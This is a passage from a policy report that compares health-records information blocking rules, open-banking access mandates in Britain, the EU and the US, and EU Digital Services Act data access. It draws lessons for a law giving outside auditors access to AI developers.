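Those who lose access can't always wait for enforcement, and some companies have sued under other laws, as Particle Health did against the records vendor Epic.

### Certification as leverage

The first public enforcement action used certification rather than fines. ONC certifies health software that meets its technical standards. Certification is voluntary, but some federal and state programmes encourage or require certified products, and hospitals can lose money if they don't use them. A vendor that loses certification may therefore lose customers.

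Congress used this dependence in the Cures Act. To keep its certification, a developer must not engage in information blocking. It must also publish APIs that allow others to retrieve records "without special effort". ONC can open a review if it reasonably believes that a developer has broken these conditions, and then act in stages:

1. It sends a notice, and the developer can respond with its own account of the facts.
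2. If the developer isn't following the rules, ONC works out a corrective plan with it.
3. If the developer doesn't carry out the plan, ONC can withdraw the product's certification or ban the company from certifying any product.

This process has practical advantages over a fine. ONC can start it without waiting for the inspector general, and a corrective plan can restore access rather than only punish the company for having denied it. In principle, a vendor whose customers need certified software also stands to lose more than $1 million.

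However, ONC may find it hard to carry out a threat to decertify a large vendor. Senator Marshall estimated that three or four companies manage about 90% of the country's electronic records. If ONC decertified one of them, thousands of doctors and hospitals that had done nothing wrong could lose payments or have to replace their systems, and the company knows this. Certification therefore gives ONC more power over small vendors than over the largest ones, which can block the most records.

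The ban covers developers of certified software, so a vendor that never seeks certification is generally not covered unless it also runs an exchange or network. AI legislators could avoid this gap by applying a duty to every developer above a certain size, as Illinois does, instead of only to those that join a voluntary scheme.

ONC is now reducing its certification criteria. In March, Senator Bill Cassidy said ONC had proposed removing 34 of about 60. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the department expects to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs. Compliance with the information-blocking ban remains a condition of certification because Congress put that condition in the Act. ONC's proposal would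 also have narrowed some of the exceptions to the ban, but ONC has postponed those decisions.

### Whether data sharing improved anyway

Companies may have changed their behaviour without waiting for the first fine. The best before-and-after evidence comes from ONC's surveys of health information exchanges, the organisations that pass records between providers. In 2019, more than 90% had experienced at least one instance of possible blocking. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the share had fallen to 71% by 2025.

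A fall of about 20 percentage points is encouraging, and it happened before the government had punished anyone. Lawyers and compliance staff may have changed contracts and policies simply because blocking had become illegal. But the survey relies on exchanges' own perceptions, which no investigator has checked, and it counts an exchange that met one obstacle all year the same as one that met hundreds. ONC warned that although fewer companies may be blocking information, some could be doing so frequently.

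TEFCA, a government-backed national network for exchanging health records, went live in December 2023. It had exchanged about 10 million records by January 2025 and nearly 500 million by February 2026, according to ONC's *TEFCA, America's National Interoperability Network, Reaches Nearly 500 Million Health Records Exchanged*. The total exceeded one billion by June, according to ONC's *HHS Expands Secure Access to Health Records Through the TEFCA Network*.

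The ban probably caused little of this growth. New networks often grow quickly from a small base, and some of the traffic may have moved from older channels. Most of the rise to 500 million came before ONC announced its first notices, so the notices can't have caused most of it, though the September 2025 crackdown might have helped. A count of successful exchanges also leaves out failed requests. Keane told the Senate that one company offering AI-assisted care could reach 90% of patients' records, while another could retrieve far fewer.

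Several other changes happened over the same years. Certification required vendors to build standard interfaces, which made sharing cheaper even for those that had never worried about a fine. Medicare's payment rules rewarded hospitals for using the certified products. Kaine told the hearing that emergency rules during the Covid-19 pandemic had also improved the exchange of records, though many of those rules later lapsed. Neither the survey nor the network totals include a comparison group that was exempt from the ban but faced the same standards and payments, so they can't separate the ban's effect from that of the other changes. When Marshall asked what makes sharing work, Keane first named clear standards and tools to test whether products meet them.

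### Designing a ban for AI auditors

Enforcement at the pace seen in health records would be far too slow for AI. The first notices came just over nine years after the Cures Act passed. If Congress banned blocking AI auditors in January 2027 and enforcement took as long, the first notices would go out in 2036. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to test it. A developer can replace a model several times while one agency waits for another to finish a rule.

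Legislators could avoid much of that delay by putting the core definition, the minimum access and the penalties in the statute, with a single starting date. The enforcer could still add technical detail later. Giving one agency the power to receive complaints, investigate and impose penalties would also help. AI developers should meet the "should have known" standard that applies to health software developers, since the largest have lawyers and engineers who can work out how a query limit or a missing log will affect an audit. The more lenient standard for providers makes sense for a small clinic, but it would give an AI company a reason not to put its decisions in writing.

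An AI law would also need a standard interface for auditors, like those used for health records. A patient's app can request records in a common format, but an auditor has no equivalent way to request activations from a chosen layer or the transcripts behind an incident. Without one, a developer can comply slowly and blame technical difficulties, and the enforcer would have trouble proving otherwise. A standard interface, tested before a model's release, would make some refusals easier to detect, though it wouldn't help with access to interviews or internal documents.

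Certification is the hardest part to copy. American AI regulators can't withdraw a certificate that developers need, because no such certificate exists. California's new schemes designate or register the auditors, not the models. The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but it may hesitate to take such a drastic step over a disputed request for logs.

Government purchasing might be a substitute. A state could buy AI services only from developers that cooperate with qualified auditors, and suspend new contracts during a dispute. Officials could then penalize a developer without first proving what an executive knew. This would work best while the state could still buy from someone else. Once an agency relied on one company's model for its daily work, cutting off that company would hurt the agency too, much as decertifying a dominant records vendor would hurt hospitals.

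## Open banking: how Britain, the European Union and the United States made banks share data

In Britain, the EU and the US, open banking lets a customer authorise an outside company, such as a budgeting app or a lender, to read her account or make payments from it. Her bank would often prefer to keep that business for itself. The three governments took different approaches to making banks share the data. British officials started with nine named banks, a technical standard and a launch date, whereas the American health department had spent years defining information blocking before it could punish anyone for it.

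British customers had made about 15 million open banking connections by July 2025. EU banks have had to give access since 2018, but regulators and payment companies have argued for most of that time about whether the access works. The US Congress acted first, in 2010, but the US consumer finance regulator still has no rule it can enforce.

### Britain: nine banks and one standard

In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, found that only about 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year, which gave the large banks little reason to compete for them. Its Retail Banking Market Investigation Order of February 2017 required the nine largest providers of current accounts to give authorised outsiders access to those accounts. The nine were Allied Irish Bank, Bank of Ireland, Barclays, Danske, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, RBS (now NatWest) and Santander.

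The order also made the nine banks pay for a new organisation, the Open Banking Implementation Entity, now called Open Banking Limited. They did not control it. A trustee approved by the CMA ran the project, consulted banks, financial technology companies ("fintechs") and consumer groups, and could decide when they disagreed. The organisation did four main jobs:

1. It wrote one standard for the banks' APIs, so that a company that had connected to one bank could reuse most of the work for the other eight.
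2. It kept a directory that a bank's computers could check to confirm that a regulator had authorised the company asking for data.
3. It wrote guidelines for the screens a customer sees when she gives permission, because some banks' early versions were long enough to put people off.
4. It published monthly figures for each bank, including how often its API was available, how fast it answered and how many requests failed.

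If a bank fell behind, the CMA could issue directions, which are binding instructions to take a specific action by a set date. Five of the nine banks were not fully ready for the launch on 13 January 2018, so the CMA gave each of them directions with its own timetable. Six banks had finished the whole programme by January 2023, and the other three finished in 2024. This was slow, but customers could use most of the system from the first year.

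The CMA did all this without the power to fine a bank for breaching the order, though it could take the bank to court. Parliament gave it that power in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and that part of the Act took effect in 2025. Unlike an investigator of American hospitals, the CMA didn't have to prove what anyone knew, only that a bank such as Barclays had missed a deadline or that its API didn't meet the standard.

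Open Banking Limited counted one million users in January 2020 and about 15 million in July 2025, though somebody who uses two apps may be counted twice. Requests to the banks' APIs rose from 67 million in 2018 to nearly six billion in 2020. These numbers show that the connections work well enough for people to keep using them, but don't measure how many people gave up halfway.

An independent review in 2021 found bullying and weak governance at the implementation body, and the trustee resigned. The CMA had given that one person a great deal of discretion and hadn't supervised him closely enough.

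### The European Union: a ban on obstacles

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, gave customers a right to use authorised payment and account-information services, and required every bank with online accounts to cooperate with the companies providing them. A bank may not require these companies to sign a contract with it first, which leaves it little opportunity to charge for basic access. A bank can refuse a company if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorised access, but it must tell its regulator.

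The detailed technical rules, which took effect in September 2019, come closer to a duty not to block access than anything in the British order. A bank that builds a dedicated API must ensure the API doesn't create "obstacles" for outside providers. The API must be as available and as fast as the bank's own website or app, and the bank must publish quarterly figures for both and offer a test version six months before launch. If the API fails, outside providers can use the customer's ordinary online banking, unless a national regulator has exempted the bank because its API works well and is widely used.

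The fallback gave banks a reason to build a good API, since a bank whose API worked badly lost the exemption. But the EU left the choice of standard to the industry, which produced several, and thousands of banks interpreted them differently. An API could technically comply even if few of an outside provider's customers managed to connect through it.

In June 2020 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank regulators, published an opinion on what counts as an obstacle. Its examples include making a customer type in her account number, making her prove her identity twice for one payment, asking her to confirm to the bank a consent she has already given to the app, and requiring the app's owner to register separately with the bank. Sending the customer to the bank's site to log in isn't an obstacle in itself, but becomes one if it adds needless steps or prevents her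 from using the fingerprint or face check her bank normally accepts.

Each of these practices stops short of refusal and has an innocent explanation, usually security. But a customer who has to find and type a 22-character German account number on a phone may well give up. The opinion made enforcement easier because a regulator could now point to a named practice instead of arguing about what "obstacle" means.

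Enforcement still depended on national regulators, some of whom did much less than others. In February 2021 the EBA issued another opinion telling them to make banks remove the obstacles by 30 April at the latest, and to withdraw exemptions or impose fines if banks failed to do so. When the European Commission reviewed the directive in 2023, it concluded that outside providers still faced obstacles and that national regulators had inconsistent powers.

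The Commission's proposed replacement is a Payment Services Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. It lists prohibited obstacles in the law itself, including most of those in the EBA's opinion. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The new rules have a long transition period, so the 2015 directive and its technical rules still govern access, and the move from a general ban to a statutory list will have taken more than a decade.

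### The United States: a right without a working rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, requires financial institutions to give consumers their account data on request. But the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* points out that this duty is "subject to rules" made by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB began work on the rules only in 2016, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, and did not complete them until October 2024.

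The 2024 rule covered credit cards and ordinary payment accounts. It required banks to build an interface for outside developers and barred them from charging for it. Reg Report's *Final rule mandates no charge for transferring personal financial data* (2024) gives a timetable running from April 2026 for the largest institutions to April 2030 for the smallest covered ones. The rule also borrowed monthly performance figures and a procedure for recognising industry standards from the British approach.

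Banks sued within hours. After the change of administration, the CFPB asked the court in May 2025 to strike down its own rule. In July it instead asked for time to rewrite the rule. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the judge in Kentucky paused the case but kept the compliance dates, which an earlier order had pushed back by 90 days.

Those dates didn't last either, because on 29 October 2025 the same court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it had finished the new one. Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the court found the banks would probably win, they would otherwise spend money on compliance that they could never recover, nobody else would suffer substantial harm, and an injunction would serve the public interest. The finding about costs would worry anyone drafting a similar rule for AI, since building an interface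 costs money before it benefits anybody.

The CFPB and the Financial Technology Association, a fintech trade group that had joined the case to defend the rule, appealed. On 30 March 2026, the appeals court paused the case at the banks' request. Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB’s open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026) reports the banks' argument that a decision would hardly matter because the CFPB had already conceded that its rule was unlawful. The original April deadline passed two days after the pause. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice".

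The CFPB had meanwhile reopened the main questions, including who may ask for data and whether banks can charge for it, and received more than 13,900 comments. It sent a new proposal to the White House for review on 6 August 2026. Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026) reported that the proposal was still under review in October, with the usual 90-day period due to end in early November. Once the White House clears the proposal, the public can comment on it before the CFPB writes a final version. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expect another lawsuit, from either the banks or the fintechs, depending on how the proposal handles fees.

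Some of this is bad luck with an election, but Congress also left a lot open. The statute lets consumers act through "agents, trustees, or representatives" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*, 2025), and the banks dispute whether a fintech app counts as one. The statute also doesn't mention fees. An AI law that promised "appropriate access for qualified auditors" and left the rest to an agency would invite the same disputes over who qualifies and whether they can be charged for access.

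Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general might argue that they can enforce the rule's existing text. New York legislators have also introduced two bills that would ban fees, limit refusals to specific known risks and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both were still in committee in October.

### How JPMorgan put a price on access

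Most American apps get bank data by paying aggregators, companies such as Plaid that maintain connections to thousands of banks. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* reported in July 2025 that banks had typically provided the data for free, but that JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, had told aggregators it would start charging. The CFPB had just withdrawn its support for the rule that would have banned such charges.

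JPMorgan had a case for charging for data access. It received 1.89 billion requests in one month, and only 13% of them followed from something a customer was doing at the time, according to PCBB (2026), a bank that serves other banks. The remaining 1.6 billion or more were background requests. A JPMorgan spokesperson said that charges would "incentivise more responsible data access behaviours", as quoted in BIIA's *Industry fears fees will hand advantage to incumbents over challengers*. Banks pay to build and protect the systems that handle these requests, and free access gives an app no reason to check a balance once a day instead of every hour. But the 13% figure doesn't show that the background requests were wasteful, because a budgeting app that warns people before they go overdrawn has to check their accounts when they aren't using it.

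The proposed prices could have cost Plaid up to $300 million a year. Fintech and crypto companies complained that the prices were high enough to put some firms out of business, and nearly all of them refused to negotiate. But Plaid signed an agreement in September, and Dan Quan, a former CFPB official, said in Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025), "The biggest player has already caved." By November, JPMorgan had paid agreements with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, which together made more than 95% of outside requests for its data. The bank later said its agreements covered all the aggregators using its APIs, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026).

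EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out* reports that the aggregators negotiated the prices down and won small concessions, but the parties have not disclosed the terms, so outsiders cannot compare the fees with the bank's costs. So far there is little direct evidence that the fees have shut anyone out. Plaid said it had no plans to pass the fees on. Visa closed its American open banking business the day after the CFPB reopened the fee question. Observers blamed the threat of fees, but they were speculating.

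Even so, a price can keep an app out as a refusal would, and in some ways more effectively. A bank that refuses an app has to give a reason, which a regulator can test, whereas a bank that quotes a price has agreed to share the data, even if the app's owner can't pay and gets nothing. JPMorgan's fees vary with what the data is for, and BIIA reports that the bank planned to charge for payments-related access. Apps that let people pay directly from their accounts compete with bank cards, so the bank can charge the most for the uses that most threaten its own business. A fee that Plaid can afford may also put a start-up out of business. Laura Huntley of the consultancy FTI told Bloomberg Government that excessive charges would raise "a barrier to entry to smaller fintechs".

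Fees are hard to remove once companies have started paying them, and Huntley and another analyst both thought the CFPB would struggle to ban those already written into contracts. JPMorgan therefore settled much of the question of fees in a few months, while the CFPB was still deciding what to ask. The CFPB reportedly plans a compromise in which banks answer a certain number of requests for free and may charge for the rest.

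In the Financial Technology Association's *Joint Trades 1033 Letter to Acting CFPB Dir. Vought* (2026), fintech and retail groups argue that fees would make the US an outlier because nearly every G7 country provides basic financial data free. Their members have a financial interest in free access, but the groups are right about payment accounts in Britain and the EU. However, a separate 2023 European Commission proposal would let holders of other financial data, such as savings and insurance records, claim reasonable compensation for sharing it.

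Per-query charges would hurt AI auditors because a fairness audit needs a hundred times as many queries to cut its error to a tenth, and would therefore cost a hundred times as much. A developer could charge little for a rough audit but make a precise one unaffordable, without refusing any request. An AI law should give auditors enough free queries to answer the audit question, cap any further charge at the developer's published cost, and require access to continue during billing disputes.

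### Which features went with working access

| Feature | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | Nine, by name | Every bank with online payment accounts | Most banks, in phases by size |
| Technical standard | One, written by a body the banks paid for | Several, written by industry groups | Industry standards, with official recognition planned |
| Performance figures | Monthly, from a central body | Quarterly, on each bank's website | Monthly under the 2024 rule, now unenforced |
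| Who deals with slow banks | CMA, through directions | National regulators | CFPB, barred by a court |
| Fee for basic access | None | In effect none | Set by contract |

The most informative comparison is between Britain and the rest of the EU, because their banks had much the same legal duty. Britain was still a member when the payments directive took effect, and it kept the same basic rules after leaving. But British banks also had a common standard, a central monitor and a regulator that issued directions, which French banks, for example, did not. Access seems to have become routine sooner in Britain, which suggests that these additional measures helped.

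The comparison can't show which part of the British package helped, because Britain introduced all of it at once. Britain also had other advantages, since nine banks held most of the accounts and customers had been able to send instant payments since 2008. Nobody publishes an EU-wide count of users on the British definition, so the claim that Britain did better rests partly on what regulators and payment companies say about obstacles. With three cases and at least five differences between them, the evidence makes the British package a reasonable bet but doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

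In the United States, much of the access to bank data works without an enforceable rule. American Banker reports that Wells Fargo, Citi and many others have signed agreements with data aggregators, and that Truist, a large regional bank, joined them in March 2026. Customers wanted the connections, and the banks wanted to end screen scraping, in which an app logs in with the customer's password and copies the data.

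Aggregators have some bargaining power because they can scrape data through customers' logins if a bank makes its API too expensive. When Wells Fargo sent the aggregator Trustly two cease-and-desist letters and told it to use Akoya, a data network backed by banks, Trustly stopped using the bank's logo but kept scraping. AI auditors can query a public chatbot without permission, but they have no comparable way to reach activations, training data or internal logs. A voluntary market for auditor access would therefore probably work worse than the American market for bank data.

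### What an AI law could copy

Naming the firms would be easy because only six companies made the White House pledge in December, fewer than the banks in the British order. A regulator could give each one a timetable. Smaller developers could follow later, once the interface existed and cost less to adopt.

Developers could also pay for an independent body to design the standard interface that auditors still lack, as the nine banks did for fintechs. A six-month test version, as in the EU, would let auditors find faults before they needed the interface. The EU also requires banks to give outsiders service as good as their own customers get. A similar rule could require developers to give auditors tools as fast as those their own safety staff use. If the interface failed, auditors could work under supervision on the developer's premises.

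Performance figures need more adaptation. A British bank answers millions of requests, so 99% availability is a useful measure of its performance. A developer might face only five audits a year, and an average over so few could hide how it handled the most important request. The monitoring body would do better to publish each request with the date, the reply and any reason for delay, leaving out confidential details. The EBA's approach seems more promising for interviews and internal documents, which no API can handle well. A list of known obstacles, such as requiring every question in advance or having a manager sit in on interviews, would give the regulator specific practices to order a developer to stop.

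Other features work only because the customer has agreed. AI legislators could copy the official register of authorised companies, but they would have to settle in law the questions that a customer's consent settles in banking. Auditing would also lack the pressure that customers put on banks. Thousands of people notice within a day when a budgeting app stops updating, and some of them complain to the bank. But only the auditor is likely to notice if a developer takes three weeks to answer a request, and an auditor who hopes to be invited back may be reluctant to complain.

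## Platform data in the European Union: access for researchers and auditors

Unlike the health-records and banking rules, the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, lets researchers and auditors ask a company for its own information to check how its service affects the public. That makes the Act the closest working precedent for a law on AI auditing. It also lets a national regulator order a platform to give internal data to an approved researcher. But by mid-September 2026, almost eleven months after this form of access became available, no regulator had approved a researcher.

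The Act's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children or public health. Outsiders can check that work in three ways.

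| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Vetted researchers | Auditors the platform hires |
| What they can see | Data already public on the service | Internal data | All relevant data and premises |
| Who approves access | The platform | A national regulator | Nobody; the platform must cooperate |

### Public data on the platform's terms

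Under Article 40(12), a researcher who wants to study a systemic risk asks the platform for public data, such as posts and view counts. The platform writes the application form, decides whether she qualifies, and usually supplies the data through a research API.

Few researchers receive all the platform data they request. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed 116 researchers in spring 2025 for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Of the 27 who had applied to a platform's access programme, two received all the data they requested, 16 received part of it and nine received none. The regulator recruited respondents through research networks, so researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

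Some platforms refuse researchers much more often than others. WIRED's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* (2026) gives figures from a German project that tracks applications. Platforms had approved 20 of 46 applications and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23. Researchers report outcomes to the project voluntarily, and its coordinator thinks the true rejection rate is higher.

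Disputes over access can last a very long time even when the approval rate is high. The Slovak research institute KInIT first applied for TikTok's research API in December 2023. In July 2025 it was still contesting TikTok's reasons for rejecting its second application, according to its *When Research APIs Close the Door*. Other applicants can't tell what they are applying for. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a Berlin nonprofit that studies elections, told the European Commission that LinkedIn's form didn't specify which API researchers would get. The only public API LinkedIn had built to comply with regulation gave users access to their own data.

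### What the research interfaces leave out

Approval doesn't guarantee useful data. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) compared the interfaces of X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta and identified "audit blind-spots", where outsiders could not verify how the platforms moderated or amplified content.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report measurements of the gap. Their team ran dummy accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post the recommendation feeds delivered, with all its attached data, and then requested the same posts through the platforms' research APIs.

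| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields sent to a user's browser | 236 | 186 |
| Data fields available to researchers | 100 | 32 |
| Posts researchers could not retrieve | 49%, because the account had too few followers | 18% to 23%, because they became unavailable within weeks |

Most of the missing fields were those that show what the platform did, such as labelling a post or showing it to fewer people. TikTok had removed many of the missing posts for breaking its rules, and political posts disappeared about twice as often as others. Some had already reached millions of viewers. A researcher investigating election interference would therefore lose much of the most relevant evidence.

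Privacy may justify some of these omissions. A person with 80 followers might not expect to appear in a research dataset, even if Instagram recommended her post to strangers. Privacy is a weaker reason for hiding the platform's own decision to demote a post. Bekavac and Palmieri also point out that X sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

The team could measure the omissions only because it had collected its own copy of the feeds. AI auditors would need a similar check. A developer could give them access to a version of the model that differs slightly from the one customers use, or leave out the log entries that show when a filter was triggered. An auditor who also had ordinary customer accounts could compare the two versions. Those accounts would not let her check internal logs, so a law would have to specify which fields the logs must contain.

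### The first fine for obstructing researchers

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act. Bekavac and Palmieri attribute €40 million of the fine to X's obstruction of researchers. The Commission found that X defined eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, tightly limited the amount and duration of access, and used its terms of service to forbid researchers from collecting public data themselves.

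The decision also confirms that a platform can't use prices to restrict research, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Article 40(12) doesn't mention fees, but the Commission treated a restrictive price as a breach of the duty to give access. The American statute on bank data doesn't mention fees either, and JPMorgan was able to start charging for access.

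The Commission imposed this penalty a little over two years after the duty began to apply. No one appears to have paid a penalty under the American health-records ban, which is now ten years old. The Commission had the advantage of being able to investigate and fine X without referring the case to another agency.

Researchers have waited much longer than two years for results, though. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and X challenged the fine in February 2026. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access, screen them faster and stop using contracts to bar them from scraping public data. X has six months to carry out the plan, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). If X meets that deadline, the changes will arrive in January 2027, just over three years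 after the case began.

X's commitments may also achieve less than researchers hope. The Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, judged the plan insufficient, especially its arrangements for an outside audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and that X could still use technical measures against researchers who scrape data.

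Meta and TikTok face similar accusations. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, because burdensome procedures and tools left researchers with partial or unreliable data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Both companies defend their tools, and TikTok told WIRED that it would welcome more guidance from regulators. The cases appeared to still be open in July 2026.

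### Researchers who sued

In April 2024, without waiting for the Commission, Democracy Reporting International applied with the Society for Civil Rights, a German legal group, for data from X on political debate before Germany's federal election. X refused in November. Democracy Reporting International sued in February 2025, the month of the election, and WIRED reports that the court ruled X should have granted access.

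X later refused the same organisation data for research on Hungary's election. This time a Berlin court held that the researchers should have sued in Ireland, where X has its European base, and the case continued only because they won an appeal. Duncan Allen, a research officer at the organisation, said it has to work out each time whether a lawsuit is worth the cost.

A researcher can therefore get a ruling sooner by suing than by waiting for a Commission investigation. But the first judgment didn't stop X from refusing the next request, and few research groups can afford to litigate before every election. Peers also notes that the EU's courts haven't settled whether private parties can enforce the Act. An AI law could state from the start that an auditor may sue, and in which court.

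### Internal data by order of a regulator

Article 40(4) takes the decision away from the platform. It existed only on paper until the Commission adopted a delegated act, a set of detailed rules, in July 2025. These rules created an online portal for applications, described the types of data researchers can request and set up a procedure for mediation, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. The route opened in late October 2025 and works as follows:

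1. The researcher files a separate application for each service she wants to study. She can send it to the regulator in her own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base.
2. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision. If she applied at home, her own regulator gives only an opinion.
3. That regulator checks seven conditions. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, be able to keep the data secure, and show that she needs this data for this length of time. She must also be studying a systemic risk or the platform's response to it, and she must promise to publish her results free of charge.
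4. Within 80 working days, the regulator either refuses or sends the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies the data and the method of sharing it.
5. The platform must comply, unless it persuades the regulator to amend the request because it lacks the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

Researchers can ask for material that platforms have never offered through an API. Coimisiún na Meán's examples include pre-release tests of new features and change logs for moderation systems. The AI equivalents would be internal safety tests and a record of changes to a model's filters. The first projects under Article 40(4) could provide some of the earliest evidence of what such outside-the-box access adds to an audit.

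Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help researchers decide what to request. In a September keynote, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Vague catalogues can effectively prevent outsiders from getting data, because they can't request files they don't know exist.

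### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

The 103 researchers in the Irish survey who planned to apply through the new route together forecast 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them in the first six months. But regulators across the whole EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the route opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

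No researcher had obtained access by then, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Regulators had still approved nobody by 16 September, according to Weller's keynote that day. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had announced only that it was requesting data to study Google's AI-written search summaries, although *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) stated earlier in September that the group was already using vetted access to do so.

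An early refusal shows what the regulators expect. Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague on 28 October 2025 for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted to know how people made money from political content there. Ireland's regulator refused on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, because the application did not meet five of the seven conditions.

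In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi describe the mistakes they made when applying for platform data. Although they work full-time at universities, they failed to prove that they were researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They also said too little about their independence from commercial interests, their security arrangements, their choice of data and how they would publish without exposing personal information, even though their plans followed the standards that had won them research grants. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start, and to treat the application as a legal procedure.

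Much of this strictness is reasonable. An approved researcher may receive records of what millions of people read and shared, and a leak would discredit the scheme. But an applicant shouldn't have to wait nearly four months to learn that her documents are in the wrong language when a clerk could tell her on the first day.

The workload is also unevenly spread. Ireland's regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, including all seven that researchers most wanted to study. Weller reported that regulators ask applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval. These questions may prevent some refusals, but they probably cause part of the delay.

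The low number of applications has several possible explanations. Survey respondents may have been too optimistic. Funding was an obstacle for 58% of them, and only 39% had access to a secure processing environment, where they could analyse sensitive data under controls. News of early refusals may also have put others off. Platforms have had little need to refuse requests under this scheme, because none has yet cleared the regulators.

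### Yearly auditors with a right to all relevant data

Article 37 comes closer than any other existing law to imposing a duty not to block AI auditors. At least once a year, each of the largest platforms must pay an independent firm to audit its compliance with the Act. The platform must give the firm access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. It must not hamper, unduly influence or undermine the audit.

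If the auditor can't examine something, the audit report must explain why. The platform can remove confidential information from the published version, but it must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator, with reasons for the removals. In Illinois, by contrast, officials receive the same redacted copy of an AI audit as the public.

These rights haven't consistently produced thorough audits. Bekavac and Palmieri say that auditors have mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform has a process for assessing risks, without testing whether the process works. They attribute this to the auditors' methods rather than to refusals by the platforms. They also report that X received the only critical audit in the first cycle and then switched auditors.

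Some auditors do give their clients failing ratings. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub had refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites. The auditor needed independence to reach this finding but not much access, since anyone could see that the site had no such checks.

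Published audits are a poor source of evidence that platforms obstruct auditors, because a report can note a platform's refusal to show its recommendation code only if the auditor asked for it. A firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason not to ask. Illinois's AI auditors will have the same incentive and weaker access rights. Legislators could reduce the problem by listing tests that every audit must include, or by letting a regulator choose the auditor.

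### ChatGPT comes under the Act

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Digital Services Act has no category for AI chatbots, but ChatGPT can search the web, and according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, 159.1 million people in the EU use that function. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules.

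From then on, OpenAI will have a legal duty to cooperate with an outside auditor, give researchers public data, and supply internal data if a regulator orders it. The auditor will have much stronger rights than those in the company's voluntary programme, but will check compliance with the Digital Services Act rather than whether a model deceives its developers.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages, and it might likewise limit OpenAI's duties to search. A researcher could then study how ChatGPT chooses and ranks news sources, but might not get data on how it answers a suicidal teenager whose messages never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, and that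 even if the designation covers only search, the design of the underlying model, including its training data, matters because it affects the search results.

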